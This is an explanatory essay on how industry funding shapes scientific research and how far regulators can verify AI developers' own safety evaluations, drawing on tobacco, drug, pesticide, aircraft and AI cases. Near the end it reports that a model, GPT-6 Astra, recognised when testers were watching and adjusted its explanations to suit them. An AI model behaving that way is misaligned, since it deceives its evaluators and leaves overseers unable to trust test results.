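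Some scientists' careers have followed a similar path. Mitchell and McCambridge (2021), in *The 'snowball effect'*, interviewed seven alcohol researchers who had received industry money early in their careers. All seven said that the funders had not interfered with their work, and all later won grants from other sources. One said that a later project with a non-industry funder came directly from the first industry grant, and that without it "my career would have looked very different". These interviews support the part of the model in which early money attracts more money, but they do not show that the researchers' methods suited the alcohol companies, which the model also requires.

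The model also assumes that the company knows exactly how much better each scientist's method makes the drug look than it is. A real company would have to judge this from earlier papers. That was probably easy for the heart drugs, since by 1978 Morganroth and Winkle had both published work based on counting arrhythmias. It is harder to say how much the companies' choices mattered. Doctors already found the theory obvious, and Hampton blames therapeutic fashion and publication bias. The quick method might therefore have spread without company grants, though perhaps more slowly.

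### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can mislead officials without funding any research. In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) model this tactic, which they call selective sharing, in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

The model has three kinds of agent. Scientists test a new option against an old one and share their results with each other. Policymakers run no tests and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and, without inventing or altering any, passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new option look worse.

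Each scientist and policymaker assigns a probability to the new option being better. They know that the old option works 50% of the time. In one version, the new option works either 55% or 45% of the time, and they have to find out which. Suppose a scientist thinks the two rates are equally likely and then sees the new option succeed in six of ten trials. That result is about 1.5 times as likely if the true rate is 55% as it is if the rate is 45%, so the scientist's probability that the new option is better rises from 50% to 60%. Policymakers update in the same way but start out sceptical, with a probability below 50%.

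The new option is better, and the scientists usually discover this. Weatherall and colleagues found that, under many conditions, policymakers were nearly certain of the opposite by the time every scientist was more than 99% sure of the truth.

In an invented example, a heater company uses a carbon monoxide sensor that passes 50% of difficult tests. A safer sensor passes 55%, but nobody knows that yet. One hundred honest teams each test the safer sensor ten times. By bad luck, about 26 of them will see it pass fewer than five times. The company sends those 26 studies to the regulator, who has also found ten studies that nobody selected.

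| Studies the regulator sees | Successes | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 chosen by the company | 91 | 260 | 35% |
| 10 unselected | 55 | 100 | 55% |
| All 36 | 146 | 360 | 41% |

The regulator estimates that the safer sensor passes 41% of the tests, so it rejects the sensor. If the regulator, like the policymakers in the model, were deciding whether the pass rate is 55% or 45%, and started with a 25% belief that the new sensor is better, the ten unselected studies alone would raise that belief to about 71%. Adding the company's 26 studies would lower it to less than one in a million.

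Larger studies make this much harder. If each team ran 100 trials instead of ten, only about 13 of the 100 studies would point the wrong way, averaging about 47 successes each. Combined with ten unselected studies of the same size, they would give a success rate of just over 50%, so the regulator would see little difference between the sensors. Weatherall and colleagues found that, for the same total number of trials, policymakers did better when scientists ran a few large studies than when they ran many small ones.

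A company that pays for its own tests can take advantage of this. With enough money for 1,000 trials of the safer sensor, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the failures, about 450 of them. The sensor would appear never to work. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly show that the sensor was better, and the company would have nothing to publish. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production. They argue that selective sharing is often more effective, because a large field working on a hard question produces plenty of misleading results at no cost to the company. Regulators may also ignore a company-funded study.

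More scientists do not always protect policymakers from selective sharing. If policymakers keep listening to the same number of scientists while the field grows, the company can choose from more results that are misleading by chance. A long scientific debate can also help the company by giving it more time to find and circulate them.

People with no stake in the outcome can have a similar but milder effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result from each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything. An agency that gives both sides equal time at a hearing might slow its own progress towards the truth in the same way.

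### When regulators know about the selection

The policymakers in the model treat the propagandist's studies as if they were a random sample, a mistake that a real regulator might avoid. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could account for filtered evidence when they update their beliefs, but leave this for future work.

In the sensor example, the regulator could make such a correction if it knew that 100 teams had tested the sensor and that the company sent in every study with fewer than five successes. A sensor that passed half of the tests would produce about 38 such studies, and one that passed 45% would produce about 50. The company has sent only 26, which correctly suggests that the safer sensor passes more than half, even though the company chose the studies to mislead.

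This works only if the regulator knows how many studies there were. If 69 teams had tested the sensor, 26 poor results would be about what to expect from a sensor that passed half of the tests. A company has no reason to volunteer the total, so the regulator would need a complete register of studies.

A simpler response is to ignore everything the company sends. The regulator would then rely on the ten unselected studies, which are right on average. But those studies contain only 100 trials in total, so there is about a 13% chance that together they would support the wrong conclusion. The regulator would also miss any important evidence that only the company could collect. Weatherall and colleagues cite earlier work in which some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources left a group permanently divided. They are more confident in consulting as many scientists as possible,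 which made policymakers harder to deceive in their simulations.

Giving less weight to industry-funded papers is less useful against industrial selection. A sceptical official could have done this with the heart drug papers by company-funded researchers. However, Holman and Bruner report that researchers without industry funding also came to use arrhythmia counts, and their papers would have passed as independent support. To correct the error, the official would have had to question the method itself, which was standard by then.

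Unlike the simulated policymakers, real regulators can also order new tests or demand data, and they face lobbying and lawsuits. Weatherall and colleagues claim only that their model describes a process that could really happen. They use historical evidence to argue that this process helped delay action on smoking, and admit that cultural habits and political donations may have contributed to the delay.

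### Accurate research on other causes

In *Industrial Distraction*, Freeborn and O'Connor (2024) examine how a company can fund or promote sound research on other causes of a harm to draw attention away from its product. Selective sharing relies on results that are wrong by chance, but industrial distraction works even when every result is right. For example, the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The link is real, but the industry could use it to obscure the role of cigarettes.

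Freeborn and O'Connor argue that a company can mislead even people who reason correctly by choosing which sound studies to fund. Suppose a town has 100 cases of winter headaches, and a health official suspects both gas heaters and damp walls. The heater company pays for an excellent study, which shows that damp caused 40 of the cases. The official now has good evidence about damp and only a suspicion about heaters, so spending the town's money on damp-proofing is reasonable. But if heaters caused the other 60 cases, the town has spent its money on the smaller problem.

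Many companies direct attention to the people who use their products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, while firearm lobbies emphasised mental health as the cause of gun violence. In a study, Facebook argued that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation. Such research can be accurate because users do contribute to all of these problems. Companies can also promote partial remedies, such as cigarette filters and plastic recycling.

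In the best-known food case, the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, paid Harvard scientists for a review of diet and heart disease. Cristin Kearns and colleagues showed this in 2016 using internal documents. The review appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 with no disclosure of the payment. It blamed fat and cholesterol and played down the evidence against sugar. In 2018 the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed the idea of a sugar conspiracy, arguing that industry funding was normal in nutrition science at the time and that the Harvard scientists already thought fat was the main danger.

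If the historians are right, the case looks more like industrial selection than bribery. The scientists would not have changed their views for money, but the journal's readers would still have seen a review that the sugar industry had chosen to pay for. The foundation also set the review's objective and saw drafts, which goes beyond selection.

Soft-drink companies have preferred to fund research on exercise. Lack of exercise can contribute to obesity, so such studies may be sound. Northeastern University, where Freeborn works, gives Coca-Cola's funding of obesity research as an example of industrial distraction. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) describes a study of Spanish health organisations that received money from Coca-Cola between 2010 and 2016. About 70% of the articles these organisations published dealt with inactivity, rather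 than sugar, as a risk factor for obesity.

Akl and Khamis also summarise a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects looked at physical activity, and 10% looked at highly processed food, which many of the companies sell. These percentages do not show that the money changed what scientists studied. We would also need to know how often independent projects covered the same topics, and what the scientists would have done without the money.

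### How far sponsors shift research agendas

*Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (Grundy, Imahori and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of nutrition and obesity trials, which found that industry-sponsored trials were more likely than others to alter specific nutrients and less likely to try to change people's eating habits. Even if every trial was sound, an official who consulted them would find more evidence for adding nutrients to food than for taxing it or restricting its advertising.

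In a 2018 scoping review, Fabbri and colleagues mapped the existing research on how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. Grundy and colleagues summarise two kinds of evidence on this. In several surveys, life scientists said that industry funding had moved research towards commercial applications. Studies of what researchers actually worked on similarly found that sponsored research concentrated on things companies could sell and on topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The second kind of evidence is better because it doesn't depend on scientists' impressions. But it mostly shows association, and companies may have funded people who were already working on those topics.

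Other researchers argue that commercial ties have not significantly distorted academic agendas. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021) cite three works that take this view in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* They object that earlier studies on both sides relied on case studies, interviews or surveys, and that scientists may not notice what influences their choice of topic. This is a fair criticism, but it weakens scientists' reports of strong influence as much as their reports of none. They also point out that a university with no company funding may pick up a company's priorities from a university it works with, so a simple comparison of funded and unfunded researchers could miss part of the effect.

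Testoni and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by analysing 95,415 papers published in 30 leading biomedical journals between 1999 and 2018. In the papers' titles, keywords and abstracts, 40% of the most common phrases concerned molecular biology and 15% concerned cancer, but only 1% concerned the germs and carriers behind recent epidemics. Drug companies such as Roche and Merck were among the 200 institutions that appeared most often in the network of co-authors.

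They conclude that drug companies help set the agenda. The data show that these companies worked closely with leading universities, but do not show who chose the topics. Cancer is a major cause of death, so public funders had their own reasons to support research on it. The neglect of epidemic diseases looks unwise after COVID-19, but the study cannot show how much attention these diseases would have received without the companies.

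Companies can also gain influence over an agenda because researchers need their products. Canadian rules require clinical trials of cannabis to use material made to a standard that products sold in shops do not meet. Grundy and colleagues explain that researchers therefore depend on cannabis companies for this material. They found 72 papers about cannabis whose authors were funded by these companies or had other ties to them. About a fifth of the papers dealt with cannabis as a treatment and 14% with its safety and harms, so the companies' partners did not avoid the subject of harm altogether. But a university could not legally run its own clinical trial of a cannabis product from a shop.

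## Have companies changed what AI researchers study?

Like the cannabis researchers who need a company's product, most AI researchers work with models that companies built. It is easy to document how much of the field's resources companies control, but much harder to show that this control has changed the questions researchers ask, because the field has also changed for other reasons.

### Models, computing power and people

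Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson estimated that companies were building nearly all of the largest AI models by 2021. They also reported in *Science* in 2023 that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had a company co-author by 2020. According to Aitken and colleagues, they also found that Google spent more on its subsidiary DeepMind in 2021 than the US government spent on all non-military AI.

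The imbalance has continued. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, and universities built one without a company's help. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together account for 42. The research group Epoch AI compiles the list and selects models on criteria such as record performance or frequent citation, so the list omits most of the small models that universities train. It also omits research that doesn't produce a model. For comparison, researchers published about 258,000 AI papers and other works in 2024.

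The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips. That total includes universities' capacity, but Stanford HAI attributes the growth to large cloud companies' new data centres and to demand for training and running the leading models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, which makes the work harder for outsiders to reproduce.

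*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites older evidence on hiring, a 2021 study which found that a quarter of AI researchers at five top-ranked institutions moved to industry. Together these figures explain why companies can run experiments that universities can't. But universities with the same resources might have chosen the same experiments.

### Company funding and company authors

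Most studies of industry influence look at where authors work. Gnewuch and Ruas instead tracked funding, using Scopus, a large database of academic papers, to identify funders from the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers with company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Governments and nonprofits funded about half of the papers from the last five years.

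The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. A company could therefore influence a field's direction while funding only a tenth of its papers. But companies may choose to fund researchers who are already prominent, and some of their papers introduce tools that many researchers then use, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch.

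Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other two groups. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 100 means that 100 papers have at least 100 citations each. The medians are a fairer comparison because an h-index tends to rise more slowly than the number of papers. Dividing one by the other therefore favors the smallest group, which here is the company-funded one.

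The paper's full title refers to the "greater insularity" of company-funded research, but the evidence for this is weak. Researchers with company funding cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but researchers with public or charitable funding and those with no funding favoured their own groups by more. Company-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to ten fields, compared with 75% and 72% for the other groups. These small differences are poor evidence that company money has moved researchers to other topics, although categories as broad as "computer vision" could hide a change in the questions people ask within a field.

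The Scopus data also have large gaps, including NeurIPS, the biggest AI conference. Authors choose what to mention in their acknowledgements, and the analysis could not count free computing power or access to a model. Company employees presumably don't list their salaries as funding, so some papers written inside companies probably count as unfunded. The decline after 2020 may not mean that companies lost interest. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were publishing more on their own websites and on preprint servers, which host papers before peer review.

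In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Only 2.7% of all the papers were written entirely by authors with company affiliations. Estimates of industry involvement depend heavily on which papers count as industry research. Of the 100 papers that Aitken and colleagues sampled from the 2022 EMNLP conference, 44 had a company author, but company authors were the largest group on only 23.

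A university team can depend on companies even if it has no company author or company grant. Aitken and colleagues recorded which datasets, pre-trained models and previous best scores each paper relied on. Of those published in 2022, companies produced most of the datasets, most of the models and most of the scores. Reviewers like to see a new best score, and a team that wants one usually has to start from the strongest existing model. One NLP researcher told interviewers, "You're not gonna just build your own system that's gonna compete".

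Universities may adapt their topics to their budgets. In Aitken and colleagues' sample, 11 of the 50 papers by all-university teams analysed existing models or methods, which takes relatively little computing power, compared with 5 of the 44 papers with a company author. These numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance, and some academics may prefer this kind of work.

### Which safety topics grew and which faded

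*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research topics directly. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. The researchers used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then had a model sort these into eight topics. When several institutions worked on a paper, each got credit in proportion to its number of authors.

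Safety was the subject of 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. Company research grew most in testing and in alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Companies lost interest in ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants of different races differently, and left that work almost entirely to universities. Throughout the period, companies published little on policy or on what happens after a product's release.

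Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for areas where they think deployed products could do serious harm. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of these areas. The following rates, for five of the areas, are their counts divided by each group's total number of papers.

| Area | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
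| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |

Relative to their output, companies published twice as much as universities on invented facts and coding errors, which frustrate paying customers, and about a third as much on misinformation, which mostly harms people who aren't their customers. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

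The table is based on small numbers of papers, with only eight behind the misinformation figure for companies. The study's totals are also inconsistent. One table lists 1,527 company papers and another lists 1,272, after what appears to be the same adjustment for authorship. Using the lower totals would raise every rate but leave the pattern much the same. A bigger problem is that Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, so their counts miss many of the companies' safety tests.

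### Commercial interest or hard problems

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for part of this pattern. A study showing that a chatbot is addictive could help someone suing the company that makes it. Families have already sued Character.ai, whose chatbots play fictional characters, alleging that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Alignment research carries less of this risk and can improve the product, because customers want a model that does what they ask.

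The other possible explanation is that some problems are easier to study, and that new ones appeared as models improved. A researcher can put a fixed set of questions to a model before release and have the results within days. Studying whether people become dependent on a chatbot takes months and requires private records of their conversations. If difficulty were the main reason, universities would neglect the same areas, even though they have no product to protect. They neglect them almost as much, at 6% compared with the companies' 4%.

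But the companies hold the records and still published proportionately less than universities on medicine, finance and misinformation, which difficulty doesn't explain. They may have done the research and kept it private. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite press reporting that the company may have held papers back for competitive reasons. The evidence that commercial interests influence what companies publish is therefore stronger than the evidence that they influence what companies study.

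None of this establishes that companies changed what universities study. They could have done so through citations, since the average company paper on generative AI had 78 citations, compared with 22 for the average university paper. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers were several times as likely to be among the most cited 1%, even after allowing for topic. A doctoral student looking for a promising subject may well follow those papers. Researchers could test this by checking whether a topic grew at companies first and at universities a year or two later, and whether it grew most in the departments that cited company papers most.

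### Evidence from social media research

Social media research has depended on companies' data for longer. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched publication records and company announcements to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for them, or collaborated with their employees. They counted ties recent enough for the journal to expect disclosure, which meant within three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

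They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have learned of a tie from the article itself in only 20% of all the articles. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

This definition of a tie, like the one in Abdalla and Abdalla's survey of computer science faculty, includes some remote connections. One paper written with a Google employee would count as a tie, even if the new article was about a different company's platform. But public records also miss a lot of funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited these articles and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which those academics had received company funding.

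Only 21% of the authors had company ties by this measure, but most of the prominent researchers did. A tenth of the authors had 79% of all the years of company support, and almost everyone with six or more articles in the sample had a tie. Prominent researchers also judge other people's work. Among the academics who edited the articles, 34% had ties, as did 30% of the 82 peer reviewers who had agreed to be named. The published articles disclosed none of these ties. An independent researcher's article could easily have gone to an editor or reviewer with company ties, although there is no evidence that this changed any decision.

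Bak-Coleman and colleagues then grouped the articles by shared sources, which produced five subject areas. Company ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, much of which tests how people respond to false headlines, and less common in research on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads.

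A company that wanted to blame its users instead of its product would favour this division of effort. Dependence on company data doesn't explain it well, because researchers can show people false headlines without a platform's help. But the companies may have supported researchers who were already running such experiments, which would be industrial selection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether company ties changed anyone's priorities.

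Some of this probably applies to AI. Outside researchers need AI companies' records for many of the same reasons, and disclosure rules are weak in AI too. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences, does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. The percentages are less useful for AI because they come from a few general science journals, and AI researchers publish mostly at conferences and on preprint servers. AI companies also publish many papers under their own names, so readers can at least see who wrote them.

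AI research has a roughly similar division between users and platforms. Strauss and colleagues observe that when AI companies report on harm, they focus almost exclusively on malicious users, such as fraudsters, and ignore harm that may result from the companies' own pursuit of profit.

### Charitable funders also choose topics

Strauss and colleagues also attribute the growth of alignment and testing research to a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely but catastrophic events. They say it spread through the AI companies and eventually reached universities through places such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Some wealthy donors share this philosophy's concern about such events, including those who support Redwood Research through Coefficient Giving.

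A foundation can change a field the same way a company can, by funding people who already agree with it. If a graduate student can get a grant to study whether models deceive people but not to study whether chatbots are addictive, she will probably study deception. Foundations usually have no product to defend, although Good Ventures is a partial exception because it owns shares in Anthropic. Even so, foundations' grants can leave other questions unfunded.

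It is hard to say how large charities' influence is. Gnewuch and Ruas combine governments and charities in one category, and the three funders that appear most often in their data are all public: the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, a British research council and the German Research Foundation. The $200 million that Coefficient Giving directed from other donors in 2025 covers all of its causes, not just AI safety. Charity could matter far more in future if AI wealth adds as much to American philanthropy as Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects.

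Critics of AI companies also have charitable funders. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the work of Strauss and colleagues, whose list of high-risk areas includes copyright but not biological weapons. A foundation worried about extinction would have drawn up a different list and found different gaps. Even if the paper counts are accurate, someone had to decide which topics deserved more attention.

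Commercial interest and fear of catastrophe both favour alignment research, so either could explain its growth. Comparing companies might help show which matters more. Anthropic's leaders often warn of catastrophe. If that fear matters more than commercial interest, Anthropic should study different topics from a company that sells similar products without such warnings; otherwise, their topics should be much the same.

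### How to tell influence from selection

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. This would avoid the mistake of comparing two different kinds of people, but a researcher may take a company job because her interests have already changed. A grant programme with more good applicants than money would allow a better test:

1. Obtain the list of applicants to a company's grant programme, with the scores that reviewers gave them.
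2. Select the applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in ability and interests.
3. Write down in advance which topics the company would prefer researchers to avoid.
4. Have people who don't know who won sort each applicant's papers from the three years before and the three years after the decision.
5. Compare how much each group's topics changed.

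Suppose an AI company ran such a programme, and the topic it disliked was harm to users after release. These results are invented.

| Applicants | Papers on the topic before | Papers on the topic after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow winners | 30% | 16% | −14 points |
| Narrow losers | 30% | 25% | −5 points |

The winners' share fell by 14 points, but the losers' share also fell, by five points, without any company money, perhaps because the subject was going out of fashion. The best estimate of the grant's effect is therefore the difference, a fall of nine points.

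If both groups had fallen by five points, the grant would not have changed the winners' topics, but the company could still have shifted the field through industrial selection, by giving most of its grants to people who never studied harm to users. To detect this, the investigators would have to compare the earlier work of all applicants, not only the borderline cases, and then count the winners' later papers and students. The test would also miss researchers who dropped an awkward topic before applying to improve their chances. A company has little reason to share its list of rejected applicants, so the test may be easiest to try in a programme that a company runs jointly with a public funder.

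Dependence on company models requires a different test, because almost everyone uses them and few unaffected researchers are left for comparison. If a developer suddenly let outsiders download a model that they could previously only send prompts to, investigators could compare laboratories that had been using that model with laboratories that used others. If the first group soon turned to research that requires looking inside the model, the developer's restrictions had probably been holding that research back.

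## Can regulators check what AI developers report about their own systems?

Regulators can usually check only part of what AI developers report. An official who reads a system card seldom has the records behind it and often can't repeat the tests before the model goes on sale. Regulators of drugs, pesticides and aircraft also rely on evidence from the companies they regulate. The results have varied widely, depending largely on whether the regulator saw the raw data, whether anyone else could repeat the tests, and whether the people doing the checking worked for the regulator or the company.

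### Drugs, pesticides and aircraft

An American drug company runs its own trials, but it must give the FDA individual patient records as well as its conclusions. FDA statisticians can then redo the analysis, and inspectors visit some of the clinics. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the results published in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive. Companies published 37 of those but only 14 of the other 36, and they presented 11 of the 14 as positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought 94% were positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

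Raw data would not have exposed the problem with the heart drugs, because those trials accurately counted irregular heartbeats when they should have counted deaths. The FDA isn't financially independent either, since company fees cover most of the cost of its drug reviews. But a company can't choose its reviewer or decide which trials the reviewer sees.

Pesticide makers also supply most of the safety studies on their products, often from contract laboratories. In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest contract laboratories, had fabricated results. The government responded with record-keeping rules that let inspectors check whether an experiment took place as described. Those rules do not apply to review articles, which can also influence regulators.

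In 2000, three scientists from outside Monsanto published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in its weedkiller Roundup, and concluded that it posed no health risk to humans. Lawsuits later made public a 2015 email in which a Monsanto scientist proposed that company staff write a new paper and outside experts "just edit & sign their names so to speak". He recalled that the company had done the same with the 2000 review. The journal retracted the review in late 2025, citing Monsanto's undisclosed part in writing it and the review's reliance on the company's unpublished studies for its conclusions about cancer. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, maintains that the acknowledgements adequately disclosed the company's role. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer, but the review had been presented as independent work for 25 years.

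Regulators could also draw on independent studies of glyphosate. Benbrook (2019) compared the tests for genetic damage used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the World Health Organization's cancer agency. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished, manufacturer-commissioned studies, 99% of which found no genetic damage. The cancer agency relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which found evidence of it. Part of the gap may arise because more of the published studies tested complete weedkillers instead of pure glyphosate. Benbrook has also been a paid expert witness for people suing Monsanto.

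The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing employees to do much of its checking of Boeing's planes. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that pushed the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. A 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee describes a simulator session in 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result but did not tell the agency. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees.

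| Product | Raw data | Repeat testing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The FDA receives patient records | Hospitals can run new trials once the drug is on sale | FDA statisticians, doctors and inspectors |
| Pesticides | The regulator receives full study reports, which outsiders seldom see | Universities can buy the product and test it | Agency scientists, mostly using studies that companies commissioned |
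| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing kept the crucial simulator result | Outsiders had no access before the plane entered service | Largely Boeing employees acting for the FAA |

AI is closest to the Boeing case, except that most AI models need no certificate before release. Raw data for an AI evaluation would include the transcript of every run, the tools the model had, and the number of attempts. Suppose a developer reports in its system card that its model completed 30 of 100 hacking tasks. The transcripts might show that the testing software crashed in 40 of the runs. The model would then have completed half of the 60 tasks it really attempted, but a reader of the system card would see a success rate of 30%.

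### How developers produce their evidence

Anthropic's measurement of how much AI speeds up its own research is an unusually well-documented example of a developer controlling every step, because an outside group later examined it:

1. Anthropic set a threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one.
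2. It chose a measure, its own version of an index by Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks.
3. It tested its models, including some it had not released.
4. It judged the result, and concluded in an August 2026 risk report that it had probably not reached the threshold.
5. It published estimates. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the later one for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7.

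Anthropic plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reaches the threshold, so finding that it hasn't reached it yet saves the company money and trouble. But a company about to sell shares may want investors to know how fast it is moving. It isn't obvious which way these incentives would push the estimate.

After examining the claim for 11 weeks, METR reported in November that Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold. METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku system card because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

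The answer also depends on how fast the index was rising before October 2025. If it had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the ratio would be 1.9. But METR warned that the earlier growth might have been unusually slow, and if 12 points a year was normal, the ratio would be only 1.6. METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, so its data do not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the line. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it had, in remarks quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

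The public can't settle it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable but applies less to a regulator, who could read the full version in confidence.

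Other figures for AI-led research have had less scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Both companies chose the definitions as well as the measurements. Staff estimates are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

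Judgement matters even more when the threshold concerns weapons. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since a model might help a capable group make a known weapon without helping it invent a new one. But Anthropic decided how serious the help had to be to cross the threshold, and few outsiders could safely or legally repeat the underlying tests.

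OpenAI has published results that were inconvenient for it. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level, and restricted access to the model's full abilities. It also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to Tom's Hardware, the model began to recognise when testers were watching and changed its explanations to suit them. A company that wanted only to reassure officials would have had little reason to publish these results.

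A rating of "Critical" can also impress customers. When Anthropic restricted an earlier model over its hacking abilities, Sam Altman spoke of "fear-based marketing" and compared it to selling bomb shelters after announcing a bomb, as quoted in Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Still, restricting a product reduces sales, so officials with limited time would do better to check the reassuring results first.

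### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A developer can gain influence over a test that someone else runs. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had built, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only afterward that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, while Epoch kept some back for independent testing. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

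Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The gap does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, Epoch used a newer set of questions, and OpenAI may have used more computation per problem. But a customer who relied on the December score would have expected far more from the product than it delivered.

### What the law takes on trust

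The European Union comes nearest to requiring an outside check. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and have independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Developers who don't sign must still show that they comply with the AI Act, under which the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The office's enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

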